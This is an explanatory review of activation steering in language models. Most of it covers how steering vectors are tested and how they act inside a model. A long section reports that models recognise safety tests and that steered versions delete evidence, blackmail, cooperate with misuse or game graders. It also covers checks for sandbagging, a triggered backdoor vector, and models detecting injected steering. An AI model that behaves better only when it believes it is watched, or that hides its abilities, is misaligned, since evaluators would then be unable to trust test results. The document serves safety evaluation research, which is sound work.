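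She could begin with reviews in which sentiment and topic vary independently, such as kind and unkind reviews of both children's films and war films. The activations' component along the vector should depend on whether the review is kind, not on the type of film. As Joshi and colleagues point out, no test can separate two properties that always change together, so the choice of texts matters as much as the method. Passing this test would still be evidence only of association.

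Next, she could remove the component from ordinary runs. If the model relies on it, the model should get worse at matching the tone of a review it is continuing, while its grammar and choice of subject stay the same. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) shows that removal and addition can give different results. In Qwen3.5 2B, adding a direction that separates Chinese from English at layer 18 turned English output into 99.4 percent Chinese characters, compared with 2.7 percent for random vectors of the same length. The direction was sufficient to switch the language. But when the model was answering Chinese prompts, removing the direction at early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters at 89 percent. Removal made a large difference only at the last of the 24 layers, where it cut the share to 17.6 percent.

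A negative result like this does not refute the claim that the direction represents the language, because later layers may recover the language from other directions or from earlier tokens in the prompt. Removing the direction at all layers at once would be a fairer test. Success at the last layer is also limited evidence, since a change there is close to lowering the scores of Chinese tokens directly.

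The researcher should also keep the size of the intervention realistic. If positive and negative reviews normally differ by 2 units along the vector, adding 20 units tests how the model responds to activations it never produces. She could instead take the component along the vector from a run on an unkind review, insert it into a run on a kind one, and check whether the tone changes by about as much as the difference between the two reviews suggests. The patching experiment on the maze network's cheese channels used the network's own activations in this way.

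Specificity tests check whether the researcher has named the concept correctly. Luo and colleagues tried their vectors against sycophancy on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways, which gave four results. In all four, steering made the model favour the correct answer more when the user was wrong, the measure a study of sycophancy would usually report. But in three of the four, it also made the model favour the correct answer less when the user was right. In those cases, the vector seems to produce general disagreement rather than resistance to false claims. An equivalent test for sentiment would check whether the vector also makes reviews longer, simpler or more likely to mention children.

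A real representation of sentiment should also work beyond film reviews, for example in letters or news reports. Such transfer is hard to achieve. When Luo and colleagues repeated their work on sycophancy with new questions based on fact-checking data, steering reliably shifted the preference between answers as intended in only one of three models, and it did not reliably improve accuracy in any of them.

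Finally, if sentiment and topic are separate variables in the model, their vectors should combine. Adding a vector for favourable reviews and one for war films should produce favourable reviews of war films, and each vector should have about the same effect as it has alone. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question under what conditions steering vectors combine. They note that the weight changes from fine-tuning on different tasks can be added together, but edits to individual facts do not combine this way. The evidence from GPT-2-XL was a brief test with two vectors.

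Even a vector that passed every test might not be the only sentiment direction. Joshi and colleagues explain that a model may represent a concept in a plane or a larger subspace, so probes trained on different data can find different directions that each capture part of it. Two vectors at a wide angle to each other could then both be part of the model's representation of sentiment. Joshi and colleagues argue that steering may need only the right subspace, while editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying individual variables within it.

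## What happens inside a model while it is being steered?

In 2023, Turner's team was surprised that GPT-2-XL still wrote sensible text after they added a vector to its activations. Most programs would fail if someone changed the numbers in their memory while they were running. The team's transplant test suggested that the layers before the edit contribute something important to the vector. Later work has studied how the layers after the edit turn the vector into different words.

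### Comparing a steered run with an unsteered one

Activation patching usually compares runs on two prompts, such as one about the Colosseum and one about the Eiffel Tower. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compare a steered and an unsteered run on the same text. The activations are identical up to the steering layer, so every later difference comes from the vector. The researchers can then set a single connection, for example from one attention head to a later MLP, to its value from the steered run and measure how far the output moves towards the steered answer.

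They studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Qwen has 195,865 connections from the steering layer onwards, too many to patch one at a time, so they estimated each effect:

effect ≈ (change in the sender's output) · (average gradient at the receiver)

The gradient measures how strongly the final scores respond to a small change in the receiver's input. The researchers averaged it over ten steering strengths, from a tenth of the full coefficient to the full coefficient. To cover whole replies, they gave both runs the same reply and repeated the estimate at every token where the runs ranked different next words highest.

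They then built circuits from the connections with the largest effects. To test a circuit, they steered the model but reset every connection outside the circuit to its unsteered value. Circuits with between 8 and 11 percent of the connections recovered 85 percent of the steering effect. The connections outside the circuit recovered almost none of it.

In Qwen, 8 percent is still about 16,100 connections, so this is far more complex than the induction circuit, which has two kinds of head. Other effects of steering may be more spread out. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to report when someone is steering it. Disabling attention heads hardly changed how often it detected steering. Instead, the change that steering made to its activations turned, layer by layer, towards a direction shared by all the concepts tested.

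### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head has two parts. The QK part (for "query" and "key") decides where to look, by giving each position up to the current one a weight. The weights add up to 1. The OV part ("output" and "value") decides what to copy from those positions. If a_j is the weight on position j and the matrix M stands for the OV part, then the head adds this to the residual stream, leaving out rescaling:

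sum over j of a_j M h_j

Now suppose that steering adds αv at every position. The head's output becomes

sum of a_j M(h_j + αv) = (sum of a_j M h_j) + αMv

The last term doesn't depend on the attention weights, because they always add up to 1. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the term is 0.7Mv + 0.2Mv + 0.1Mv = Mv for each unit of α. Rescaling changes the term's size but not its direction. ActAdd steers only a few positions, so the term would be scaled by the share of attention those positions receive.

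This shows that a vector can act without changing where heads look, but the vector also enters the queries and keys and could change the weights. To find out whether that matters, Cheng and colleagues stored the attention weights from an unsteered run at each new token and forced the steered run to use them. They also blocked other routes:

| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering performance |
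|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights (QK) | 8.83% |
| All changes to what heads copy (OV) | 64.00% |
| Only the vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 47.00% |
| Only the vector's direct effect on the MLPs | 45.17% |

Refusal steering thus works mostly through what attention heads copy and through the MLPs, which Cheng and colleagues did not examine in detail. The QK figure may slightly understate attention's role. The stored attention weights came from runs on text that the steered model had already written, so steering could still affect attention through that text.

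The converted vectors Mv are sometimes easier to interpret than v itself. When the researchers applied Gemma's output weights to one trained vector, the top tokens included "httphttps". After one head's OV part converted the vector, the top tokens included "prohibition" and "forbidding". Another head's converted vector produced words about harm only when its sign was reversed, so this head partly works against the steering.

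### Different vectors, similar circuits

Cheng and colleagues compared steering vectors computed as a difference of averages with two kinds of trained vector on Gemma and Llama. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the circuits they acted through overlapped by about 90 percent. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of another, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10 percent.

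This helps explain why many different vectors can steer the same behaviour, because later layers can send them along the same connections. Much of the difference between the vectors may also be irrelevant to steering. The researchers could set 85 to 96 percent of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, and the entries that mattered overlapped between methods more than chance would predict.

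But a random circuit is a weak baseline. If a vector for politeness, added at the same layer, used 90 percent of the same connections, the overlap would reflect the layer more than refusal. Cheng and colleagues tested only one behaviour and one steering layer per model. Their circuits also come from comparing steered runs with unsteered ones, so they do not show that a model uses the same connections when it refuses a request without steering.

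Some independent evidence comes from *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train vectors that raise a model's accuracy on maths problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the researchers added one vector just before the final layer. More than half of the accuracy gain remained when the vector bypassed that layer's attention, and the OV part of a single head accounted for the rest. Sending the vector to any one head's queries or keys had little effect. In a Llama model, about 70 percent of the gain remained when the vector bypassed attention, but no single head accounted for the rest.

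The vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for the output of Qwen's last layer worked much more simply, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the start of the answer without steering gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement.

### Fine-tuning that learns a vector

Fine-tuning can unintentionally produce something very like steering. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose either the safe or the risky option in invented scenarios. The model can then describe itself as cautious or risk-taking, although no training example described it that way.

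The researchers restricted the fine-tuning to one MLP, at layer 22. They then compared what the fine-tuning added to the activations on 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an account of the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along the same line. For the cautious model, the tokens closest to this direction included "cautious", "lowering" and "clarinet". A steering vector trained from scratch also made the model describe its attitude to risk correctly, at least as well as fine-tuning did.

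Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemma already had a general representation of caution, which many of its circuits use, and that training only activated it. That would explain why training on choices also changes self-descriptions. The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning confined to one layer. On two other tasks, identifying a disguised city and describing an unnamed function, fine-tuning all the layers produced almost none of this generalisation. In the function task, vectors from separate training runs also pointed in quite different directions.

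*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that trained vectors also come close to full fine-tuning on maths. The researchers' explanation is that a vector can only amplify features the model already has. The results fit this explanation but do not test it, because the researchers assume it when they interpret the results.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues is a counterexample to the finding that attention patterns hardly matter. They trained a vector to make Gemma take risks only if the prompt contained a trigger. Although they added the same vector to the last token every time, the model almost always behaved correctly on new prompts like those in training. When they replaced the last token's queries with those from an unsteered run, the trigger stopped working. The vector may have made the last token attend to the trigger and copy information from it that favours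 risk. The evidence for this mechanism is preliminary, but the experiment shows that a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour, which Turner's team had failed to achieve with GPT-2-XL.

### Basins in activation space

None of this explains why a large push doesn't ruin the text. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, argue that a model's layers correct small errors by pulling activations towards certain regions, or basins. On this account, steering works when it moves an activation from one basin to another. This correction happens as the activation passes through the layers, whereas the restarts that McKenzie and colleagues observed appear in the text.

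To find the basins, the researchers rotated an activation through a full circle without changing its length and passed every point on the circle through several layers. Neighbouring points ended up close together in some stretches of the circle and spread apart in others. Activations from real text lay in the stretches where points ended up close together, with a ridge between one activation and the next. Artificial activations with the same averages and correlations generally had no ridge between them.

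In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text fell into three separate basins. Finlayson and colleagues therefore set the steering strength separately for each token, so that an English activation landed at the lowest point of the Chinese basin. The table shows how often the model's next token was Chinese.

| Steering strength | Wikipedia | Other web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Vector as first computed | 59.2% | 58.6% |
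| Best fixed coefficient | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Aimed at the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best coefficient for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% |

As the theory predicts, aiming at the bottom of the basin beat the best fixed coefficient, but only by 1 to 3 points, much less than the gain from tuning the fixed coefficient. On Wikipedia, the method fell 10 points short of the best possible choice for each token, so the bottom of the basin is often not the best target. Finlayson and colleagues describe their work as largely exploratory.

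Error correction could also explain why random vectors disrupt models less than meaningful ones do, if the layers damp some directions more than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this on six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They pushed early activations along directions for concepts such as wealth and gender, along mixtures of two concepts, and along random directions. They measured how large a push it took to change a late layer's activations by a set amount.

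Let x and y be the parts of a push along two directions, and let x₁ and y₁ be the pushes needed along each direction alone. The results fit the curve

(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₁)^p = 1

If p is 2, the model treats a mixture no differently from the two original directions. If p is larger, a mixture needs a bigger push. The researchers found p of about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. If two concepts need equal pushes, an equal mixture of them needs 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as much, or about 5 percent more when p is 2.3. The models seem to respond differently to concept directions than to random ones, but the difference is small. It also doesn't explain why, in GPT-2-XL, a random vector changed the next-word probabilities more than the anger vector did.

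### Steering as a change in the odds

A less detailed account ignores the model's parts and describes only its output. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model as if it weighed up whether some concept applies, such as whether it should answer as a narcissist would. Examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept. Steering changes the prior, meaning how likely the concept was before any evidence. In logarithms, the two simply add:

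log odds of the concept = aα + b + γN^k

Here α is the steering coefficient, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the baseline with no steering and no examples. The constants a and γ scale the effects of steering and of the examples, respectively, and k is below 1 because each new example has less effect than the last.

Suppose that a = 2, b = −8, γ = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 64 examples before the odds of the behaviour are even, since √64 = 8. With a steering coefficient of 2, it needs only 16. At 16 examples, its probability is about 2 percent without steering, 50 percent with a coefficient of 2, and 88 percent with a coefficient of 3. A small change in steering strength can therefore change the probability sharply.

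Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to yes-or-no questions about five personas. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's average answers. This is impressive for a formula with four constants, but weak evidence that the model contains anything like a prior. The three-number example from the first section involved no prior, and there too each unit of coefficient added a fixed amount to a token's score, and so to its log odds.

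The formula also fails when the coefficient becomes too large. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separately measured two models' preference for the concept and their ability to write a valid answer. Preference rose in a straight line at small coefficients and then levelled off, while the ability to write a valid answer was highest near zero and declined in both directions. Scaling up fine-tuned changes to the weights gave similar curves. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to activations leaving the region that was typical during training. Their curves fit the data well, but they assumed this explanation when fitting them.

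### Why does steering work at all?

These accounts mostly agree that steering relies on mechanisms the model already has, and some of them complement each other. For example, basins could explain why large coefficients stop helping, since a push that overshoots the target basin would add no benefit. Finlayson and colleagues think that MLPs do most of the error correction, and Cheng and colleagues left the MLPs in the refusal circuit largely unexplored.

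The 2023 question now has a partial answer for refusal. The vector reaches later layers in much the same form whatever the prompt, because attention heads copy it regardless of which positions they attend to, and some heads convert it into directions associated with refusing. This supports part of a claim about mechanism, but it does not explain why subtracting one average from another gives a vector that those heads convert in a useful way. Bigelow and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that learning to predict text leads models to represent concepts as linear directions, but they say it is unclear precisely why steering works.

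Steering failures are also hard to explain. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and that it had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini. They could not tell whether these models represent the concepts non-linearly, lack them, or were given bad steering vectors.

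## What has steering shown when used to test advanced models?

Before releasing a model, developers test it in invented situations where it could do harm, such as an office where it could delete evidence of its own misconduct. The results are useful only if the model would behave the same way in a real situation, but it may behave better if it recognises the test.

This became a practical problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. In one set of 100 such scenarios, called honeypots, the model mentioned being tested more than 80 percent of the time and never took the harmful option. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

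A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations separated test prompts from real ones and correctly classified current safety tests as tests. To find out whether the model's behaviour depends on this distinction, researchers subtract a vector for "this is a test" and see whether the model behaves worse.

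### Fourteen vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments with 14 vectors. Four came from contrast pairs, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The other ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The researchers subtracted each vector at every token. They adjusted the strength by trial and error to get large effects without ruining the text, and discarded garbled transcripts.

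On the honeypots, subtracting any of the vectors made the model mention testing less often. The most effective vectors raised the rate of misaligned actions from 0 to 8 or 9 percent, while most vectors produced rates between 0 and 5 percent. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen features. These had a smaller effect on mentions of testing and never led to a misaligned action. With 100 prompts, 1 percent is a single prompt, so small differences between vectors mean little, but a rate of 8 or 9 percent, against zero for all ten controls, is unlikely to be due to chance.

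Anthropic suggests that some of the vectors may affect what the model says about tests, while others may affect whether it recognises them. Some of the variation could also come from unequal steering strength. The contrast vectors had different lengths, and the researchers multiplied them all by the same number, so the longer ones changed the model's activations more. This can't explain the differences among the SAE features, which all had the same length.

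The effect also depended on the test:

| Test | Unsteered model mentions testing | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered (highest) | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than Sonnet 4, which suggests that evaluation awareness explains only part of the improvement. An earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and with some vectors it behaved worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots.

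In one honeypot, the model has been sharing a company's proprietary techniques with students and can delete the evidence without leaving a record. Without steering, it refused and didn't mention a test. When the researchers subtracted a "testing" vector, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Unspoken awareness of the test may therefore have contributed to the refusal. But unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios usually discuss whether they should, and the steered model didn't. Anthropic accepts that steering may simply have worsened its reasoning.

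### Does the model use these features without steering?

A claim about what a model represents needs evidence from unsteered runs, so Anthropic collected 1,000 such honeypot responses from the earlier snapshot. Among the responses that did not mention testing, the activity of four of the features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that the features matter in ordinary runs, but they explain only a small part of the variation in misalignment.

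It is also unclear what the features represent. Subtracting the "Fake or suspicious content" feature had one of the largest effects in Anthropic's automated audits, in which another model sets up scenarios and rates Claude's behaviour. In one audit, Claude was managing a mine whose runoff was poisoning villagers. The unsteered model identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part, while the steered model continued production and called the health effects a "manageable trade-off".

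A model that is worse at noticing suspicious content might also be easier to mislead in real use. If so, the experiment shows how a more gullible Claude behaves, not necessarily how Claude behaves when it believes a situation is real. The misbehaviour fits this explanation, since the steered model mostly followed harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

### The 2026 system cards

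Anthropic subtracted four contrast vectors at all layers of Claude Opus 4.6. Its controls were vectors from unrelated sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". In the automated audits, only the vector contrasting "testing" with "conversation" had a clear effect. Subtracting it moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects.

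On three tests of more drastic behaviour, including blackmail, misalignment stayed close to zero whichever vector the researchers subtracted. This is less reassuring if the model still knew it was being tested, so the researchers took activations from 50 random tokens in each blackmail transcript and gave them to an activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions suggested awareness of a test. Steering considerably lowered the share of transcripts counted as aware, but it remained fairly high. This measure is sensitive to false alarms. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness at 2 percent of tokens, independently, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, of transcripts from a model with no awareness of the test.

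Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 was deliberately doing badly on biology questions. Subtracting vectors for evaluation awareness or refusal did not significantly change its scores, so the experiment gave no evidence of hidden ability.

The increase in misuse may have a fairly harmless explanation. Anthropic notes that reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the same reasoning would also protect against misuse outside tests.

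Anthropic steered an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with three new vectors and again found moderate increases, mainly in cooperation with misuse. One of the vectors came from descriptions of agents that behave differently when nobody is watching. These descriptions involve misbehaviour as well as awareness of being watched, so the vector's effects are harder to interpret. Anthropic also used a difference between average activations as a probe for evaluation awareness. The probe's results were noisy and agreed only weakly with those of a tool that describes activations in words, so at least one of the two measures awareness poorly.

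Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses such descriptions to analyse the model's internals and reports no steering. In some transcripts, an early version of the model apparently thought it was in a fake environment and took an unauthorised action anyway. Recognising a test can therefore make a model behave worse as well as better, and an average over many scenarios could hide both effects. Anthropic reports that mentions of testing have risen significantly for Claude Sonnet 5, but that evaluation awareness has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

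### A model with a known answer

None of these experiments can confirm that a steered Claude behaves as it would in real use, because nobody knows what it would do if the same situation were real. To avoid this problem, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a language model to write Python type hints (optional labels for the kinds of data a program uses) when it believed it was being evaluated. They could then check whether steering restored its deployment behaviour. It did, even when the prompt contained a cue the model had learned to associate with testing. They built the steering vector from the model as it was before this training, so the vector could not simply have encoded the new habit.

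This is better evidence for a control claim than the Claude results, because the researchers knew the right answer. But they had taught the model only one harmless habit tied to evaluation, whereas a model's own reactions to tests may involve several signals, and steering might remove only some of them.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates two of these signals in another model, which researchers had fine-tuned to behave differently under evaluation. One direction tracks whether the situation is a test, and the other tracks which action the model will take. Steering with a version of the first direction increased test-like behaviour without a matching increase in mentions of testing. Counting those mentions can therefore miss a change in the model's behaviour.

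### Bookshelves and blackmail

In 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a large model with downloadable weights. Some control vectors changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the intended ones did, according to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post.

One control contrasted sentences about placing a book on the top shelf with sentences about placing it on the bottom shelf. When steered towards "bottom shelf", the model typically blackmailed someone. When steered towards "top shelf", it often mentioned being tested and never blackmailed anyone. Because this unrelated contrast had opposite effects depending on its sign, general damage to the model can't be the whole explanation.

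Smith concludes that laboratories should rely less on unrelated vectors as controls, but it would make more sense to use more of them. When a control changes blackmail as much as the intended vector does, it shows that the result is not specific to evaluation awareness. The finding doesn't overturn Anthropic's results on its own models, where the controls had small effects. According to the summary, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming.

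The shelf vector might work through evaluation awareness, since the model mentioned tests more when it stopped blackmailing. Awareness would then still affect blackmail, but the shelf vector would be changing awareness by accident. Other routes are possible. In *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, Gemma 3 12B blackmailed an executive in about two thirds of runs on the same prompt. The direction that distinguished those runs from the others was hard to steer with, but steering with a "desperate versus calm" direction raised or lowered the blackmail rate. A "testing" vector that happened to include some calmness could therefore reduce blackmail without working through evaluation awareness.

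### Human and automated graders

*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, a 2026 post, shows how controls can change the interpretation of a result. The researchers averaged activation differences over 270 pairs of contrasting prompts, which told Qwen3.6 27B that either a script or a human would evaluate its answer. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to kill a man or leak company secrets in invented scenarios, and steering towards the human had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that the model has different personas for different kinds of grading.

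Some results did not divide neatly into good and bad behaviour. Steering towards the human grader increased sycophancy and, on one coding test, cheating, but had no clear effect on refusals of harmful requests.

Readers proposed several controls: an unrelated contrast such as top and bottom shelf, a general contrast between humans and machines, and a contrast between anxious and relaxed moods. One reader pointed out that the original prompts varied two things at once. The script checked whether an answer was correct, while the human judged its overall quality. The reader therefore wrote prompts for all four combinations: machine and correctness (MC), machine and quality (MQ), human and correctness (HC), and human and quality (HQ). Two directions follow from their activations:

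evaluator = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2

criterion = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2

The evaluator and criterion directions sum to MC − HQ, the contrast in the original post. The original vector had a cosine similarity of 0.66 to the evaluator direction and 0.76 to the criterion direction, so it was a mixture of both. Its similarity to a "ruthless versus ethical" direction was only 0.02.

The reader then removed from each direction the part it shared with the other and steered with what was left. In each cell below, the first figure is for steering towards the human or quality side and the second is for steering towards the machine or correctness side, both at low strength. A higher reward-hacking score means the model exploited a flawed grading rule more.

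| Vector | Killing | Leaking | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54%, 88% | 72%, 88% | 13, 23 |
| Evaluator only | 72%, 72% | 72%, 72% | 12, 23 |
| Criterion only | 56%, 78% | 50%, 92% | 18, 15 |
| Random | 66%, 72% | 78%, 62% | 18, 17 |

At this strength, the criterion affected killing and leaking, while the type of evaluator affected reward hacking, so a single "automated grader" persona is too simple an explanation. At three times the strength, the division was less clear, because the evaluator direction also changed the rate of killing, from 32 to 74 percent. The original vector changed leaking from 34 to 92 percent, but the random vector had nearly as large an effect, from 94 to 48 percent, so the leaking results at that strength are little evidence of what any of the vectors mean.

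In reply, the researchers ran another control, using a steering vector made by contrasting the human-grader prompts with prompts that did not mention a grader. Steering away from "human grader" with this vector did not increase misaligned behaviour in the office scenarios, so the original effect probably did not come just from removing the idea of a human reader.

### What a control vector must match

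A control has to perturb the model as strongly as the steering vector being tested, at the same layers and tokens. Matching the vectors' lengths does not always ensure this, so Luo and colleagues scaled their directions by how much they disturbed predictions on unrelated prompts.

The researcher should also build both vectors the same way, from the same number of contrast pairs. If the two sentences in a pair barely differ, as with the trains and the bookshelves, scaling the difference up to a standard length magnifies whatever is accidental in it. A random vector, by contrast, may miss the directions that the model normally uses.

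Unrelated controls show how much behaviour changes when the vector's meaning has nothing to do with the concept being tested. Testing a rival explanation requires a control that contains the rival property but not the intended one. The four grading prompts did this for the type of evaluator and the criterion. For evaluation awareness, useful controls would include suspicion, fiction and calmness.

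Finally, one or two controls are too few, and their average can mislead. If four controls change the rate of blackmail by +30, −30, +20 and −20 points, their average effect is zero, but a "testing" vector that changes it by 25 points is unremarkable. Trying several test vectors also makes it more likely that one will beat every control by chance. With four test vectors and five controls, all equally irrelevant, a test vector will have the largest effect four times in nine. The size of the gap between the test vectors and the controls therefore matters more than which vector has the largest effect.

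### Persona vectors

Researchers also use steering vectors to monitor a model's character. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. For each trait, they collected responses under system prompts that encouraged it and others that discouraged it, then subtracted the average activations of the second set from those of the first. Adding a vector brought out its trait, which supports the claim that the vector can control the model's behavior.

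The researchers also measured activations without steering. The component along a persona vector just before a response helped predict how strongly the response would show the trait. When fine-tuning changed a model's character, its activations shifted along the corresponding vector. These results support part of a representation claim because the model produced the activations by itself, but they are correlations. The researchers also added persona vectors during fine-tuning to reduce the pressure on the weights to learn an unwanted trait, a use that depends only on the control claim.

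The post on automated grading adapted their method of scoring traits and shows why the scores need replication. It reported that steering towards an automated grader made Qwen less agreeable and more Machiavellian. In the reader's replication at the higher strength, agreeableness fell from 77 to 62 out of 100, but Machiavellianism stayed at 34. It rose to 44 only when the reader used the evaluator direction by itself. The vector can clearly change how the model presents itself, but it is less clear which trait it changes.

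### Injecting concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) used steering to test whether models can notice their own internal states. Lindsey added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The important cases are those where the model reports an injection before the concept has appeared in its text, because after that it could guess the concept from its own steered writing. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength.

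This result is evidence that what the model says about its state sometimes depends on that state. It is weaker evidence about how the model represents the concept, because the researcher put the vector there. It also does not show that the model monitors its ordinary activations in the same way.

Training can make detection much more reliable. *Steering Awareness* fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors, and the best detected 95.5 percent of them on concepts outside its training data. Activations evidently contain enough information to reveal steering, but models without this training may not use it. The post on automated grading reports, with low confidence, that Qwen sometimes guessed surprisingly well which vector the researchers were adding.

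Steering could be less useful in safety tests if the model detects it. A researcher who subtracts a "testing" vector assumes that the model will then treat the situation as real. But a model that detects the change to its activations has new evidence that it is being tested.

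## Is activation engineering part of mechanistic interpretability or an alternative to it?

Anthropic's researchers changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals by subtracting "testing" vectors, but this didn't explain how the model recognises a test. Some researchers treat activation engineering as a branch of mechanistic interpretability, some as a rival to it, and others as engineering that doesn't need to explain how the model works. They disagree about which methods deserve the effort and about what "mechanistic" means.

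### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when most interpretability research concerned image classifiers. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's decision. The researchers around Olah turned to language models in 2021. Specialists in natural language processing had been studying the internals of such models since about 2016, often with similar methods, but the newcomers mostly did not engage with these specialists.

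Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings in use today. Applied to steering, they give different answers.

| Meaning | What it covers | Does steering count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds the causal mechanisms between a network's input and output | Only when it helps to find a mechanism |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes, if the researchers describe what the vector represents |
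| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that formed around Olah's research and AI safety | It depends on who did it |
| Broad cultural | All research on interpreting AI models | Yes, if the aim is to understand the model |

Most steering methods are not mechanistic interpretability in the narrow technical sense, because they change a behaviour without tracing how the model produces it. The study of refusal by Cheng and colleagues does qualify, since they used steering to find the connections that carry the effect. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that even the usual account of induction heads would fail this test, because it does not explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

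Under the narrow cultural meaning of mechanistic interpretability, Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a paper by how its lead authors entered the field, not by its methods. ActAdd probably counts because Turner came from alignment research, while the same technique developed by computational linguists might not.

### Top-down or bottom-up?

Zou and colleagues described representation engineering as "top-down" because researchers start with a concept such as honesty and look for it in the activations of a whole layer. Circuit research is "bottom-up" because it starts with neurons, attention heads and the connections between them. Braun notes that researchers in both areas try to understand networks and provide tools for monitoring and controlling them, so the labels describe their starting points more than their goals.

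Hendrycks (one of Zou's co-authors) and Hiscott argue in the AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the bottom-up approach will probably fail. They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte. If such a short explanation covered everything the model does, they reason, engineers could have built a far smaller model.

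They also cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Cheng and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since their circuit for refusal in Qwen had thousands of connections.

However, a steering vector compresses the model even more than a circuit does. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it has 4,096 numbers, or one for every two million weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that short explanations leave out edge cases, where the dangers often lie. Steering vectors have the same weakness. Tan and colleagues found that they often backfire on individual questions. The case for working top-down would be much stronger if representation-level methods could predict such failures, and the signal-to-noise ratio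 that Bhattarai and Alhanai tested is only a start.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also overstate the failures of mechanistic interpretability. They call the returns from interpretability roughly non-existent and count saliency maps among the failures, although Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to exclude them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several practical successes. The discovery of induction heads led to better versions of state space models, an alternative to transformers. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a network, led to better steering.

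### Steering as a step in interpretability

On another view, activation engineering is a use of mechanistic interpretability rather than a rival to it. Sharkey and colleagues count engineering goals among the purposes of mechanistic interpretability, and controlling a model is one such goal. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) describes the field's dominant approach as a two-step pipeline in which researchers find directions with probes, sparse autoencoders or representation engineering, and then steer the model along them.

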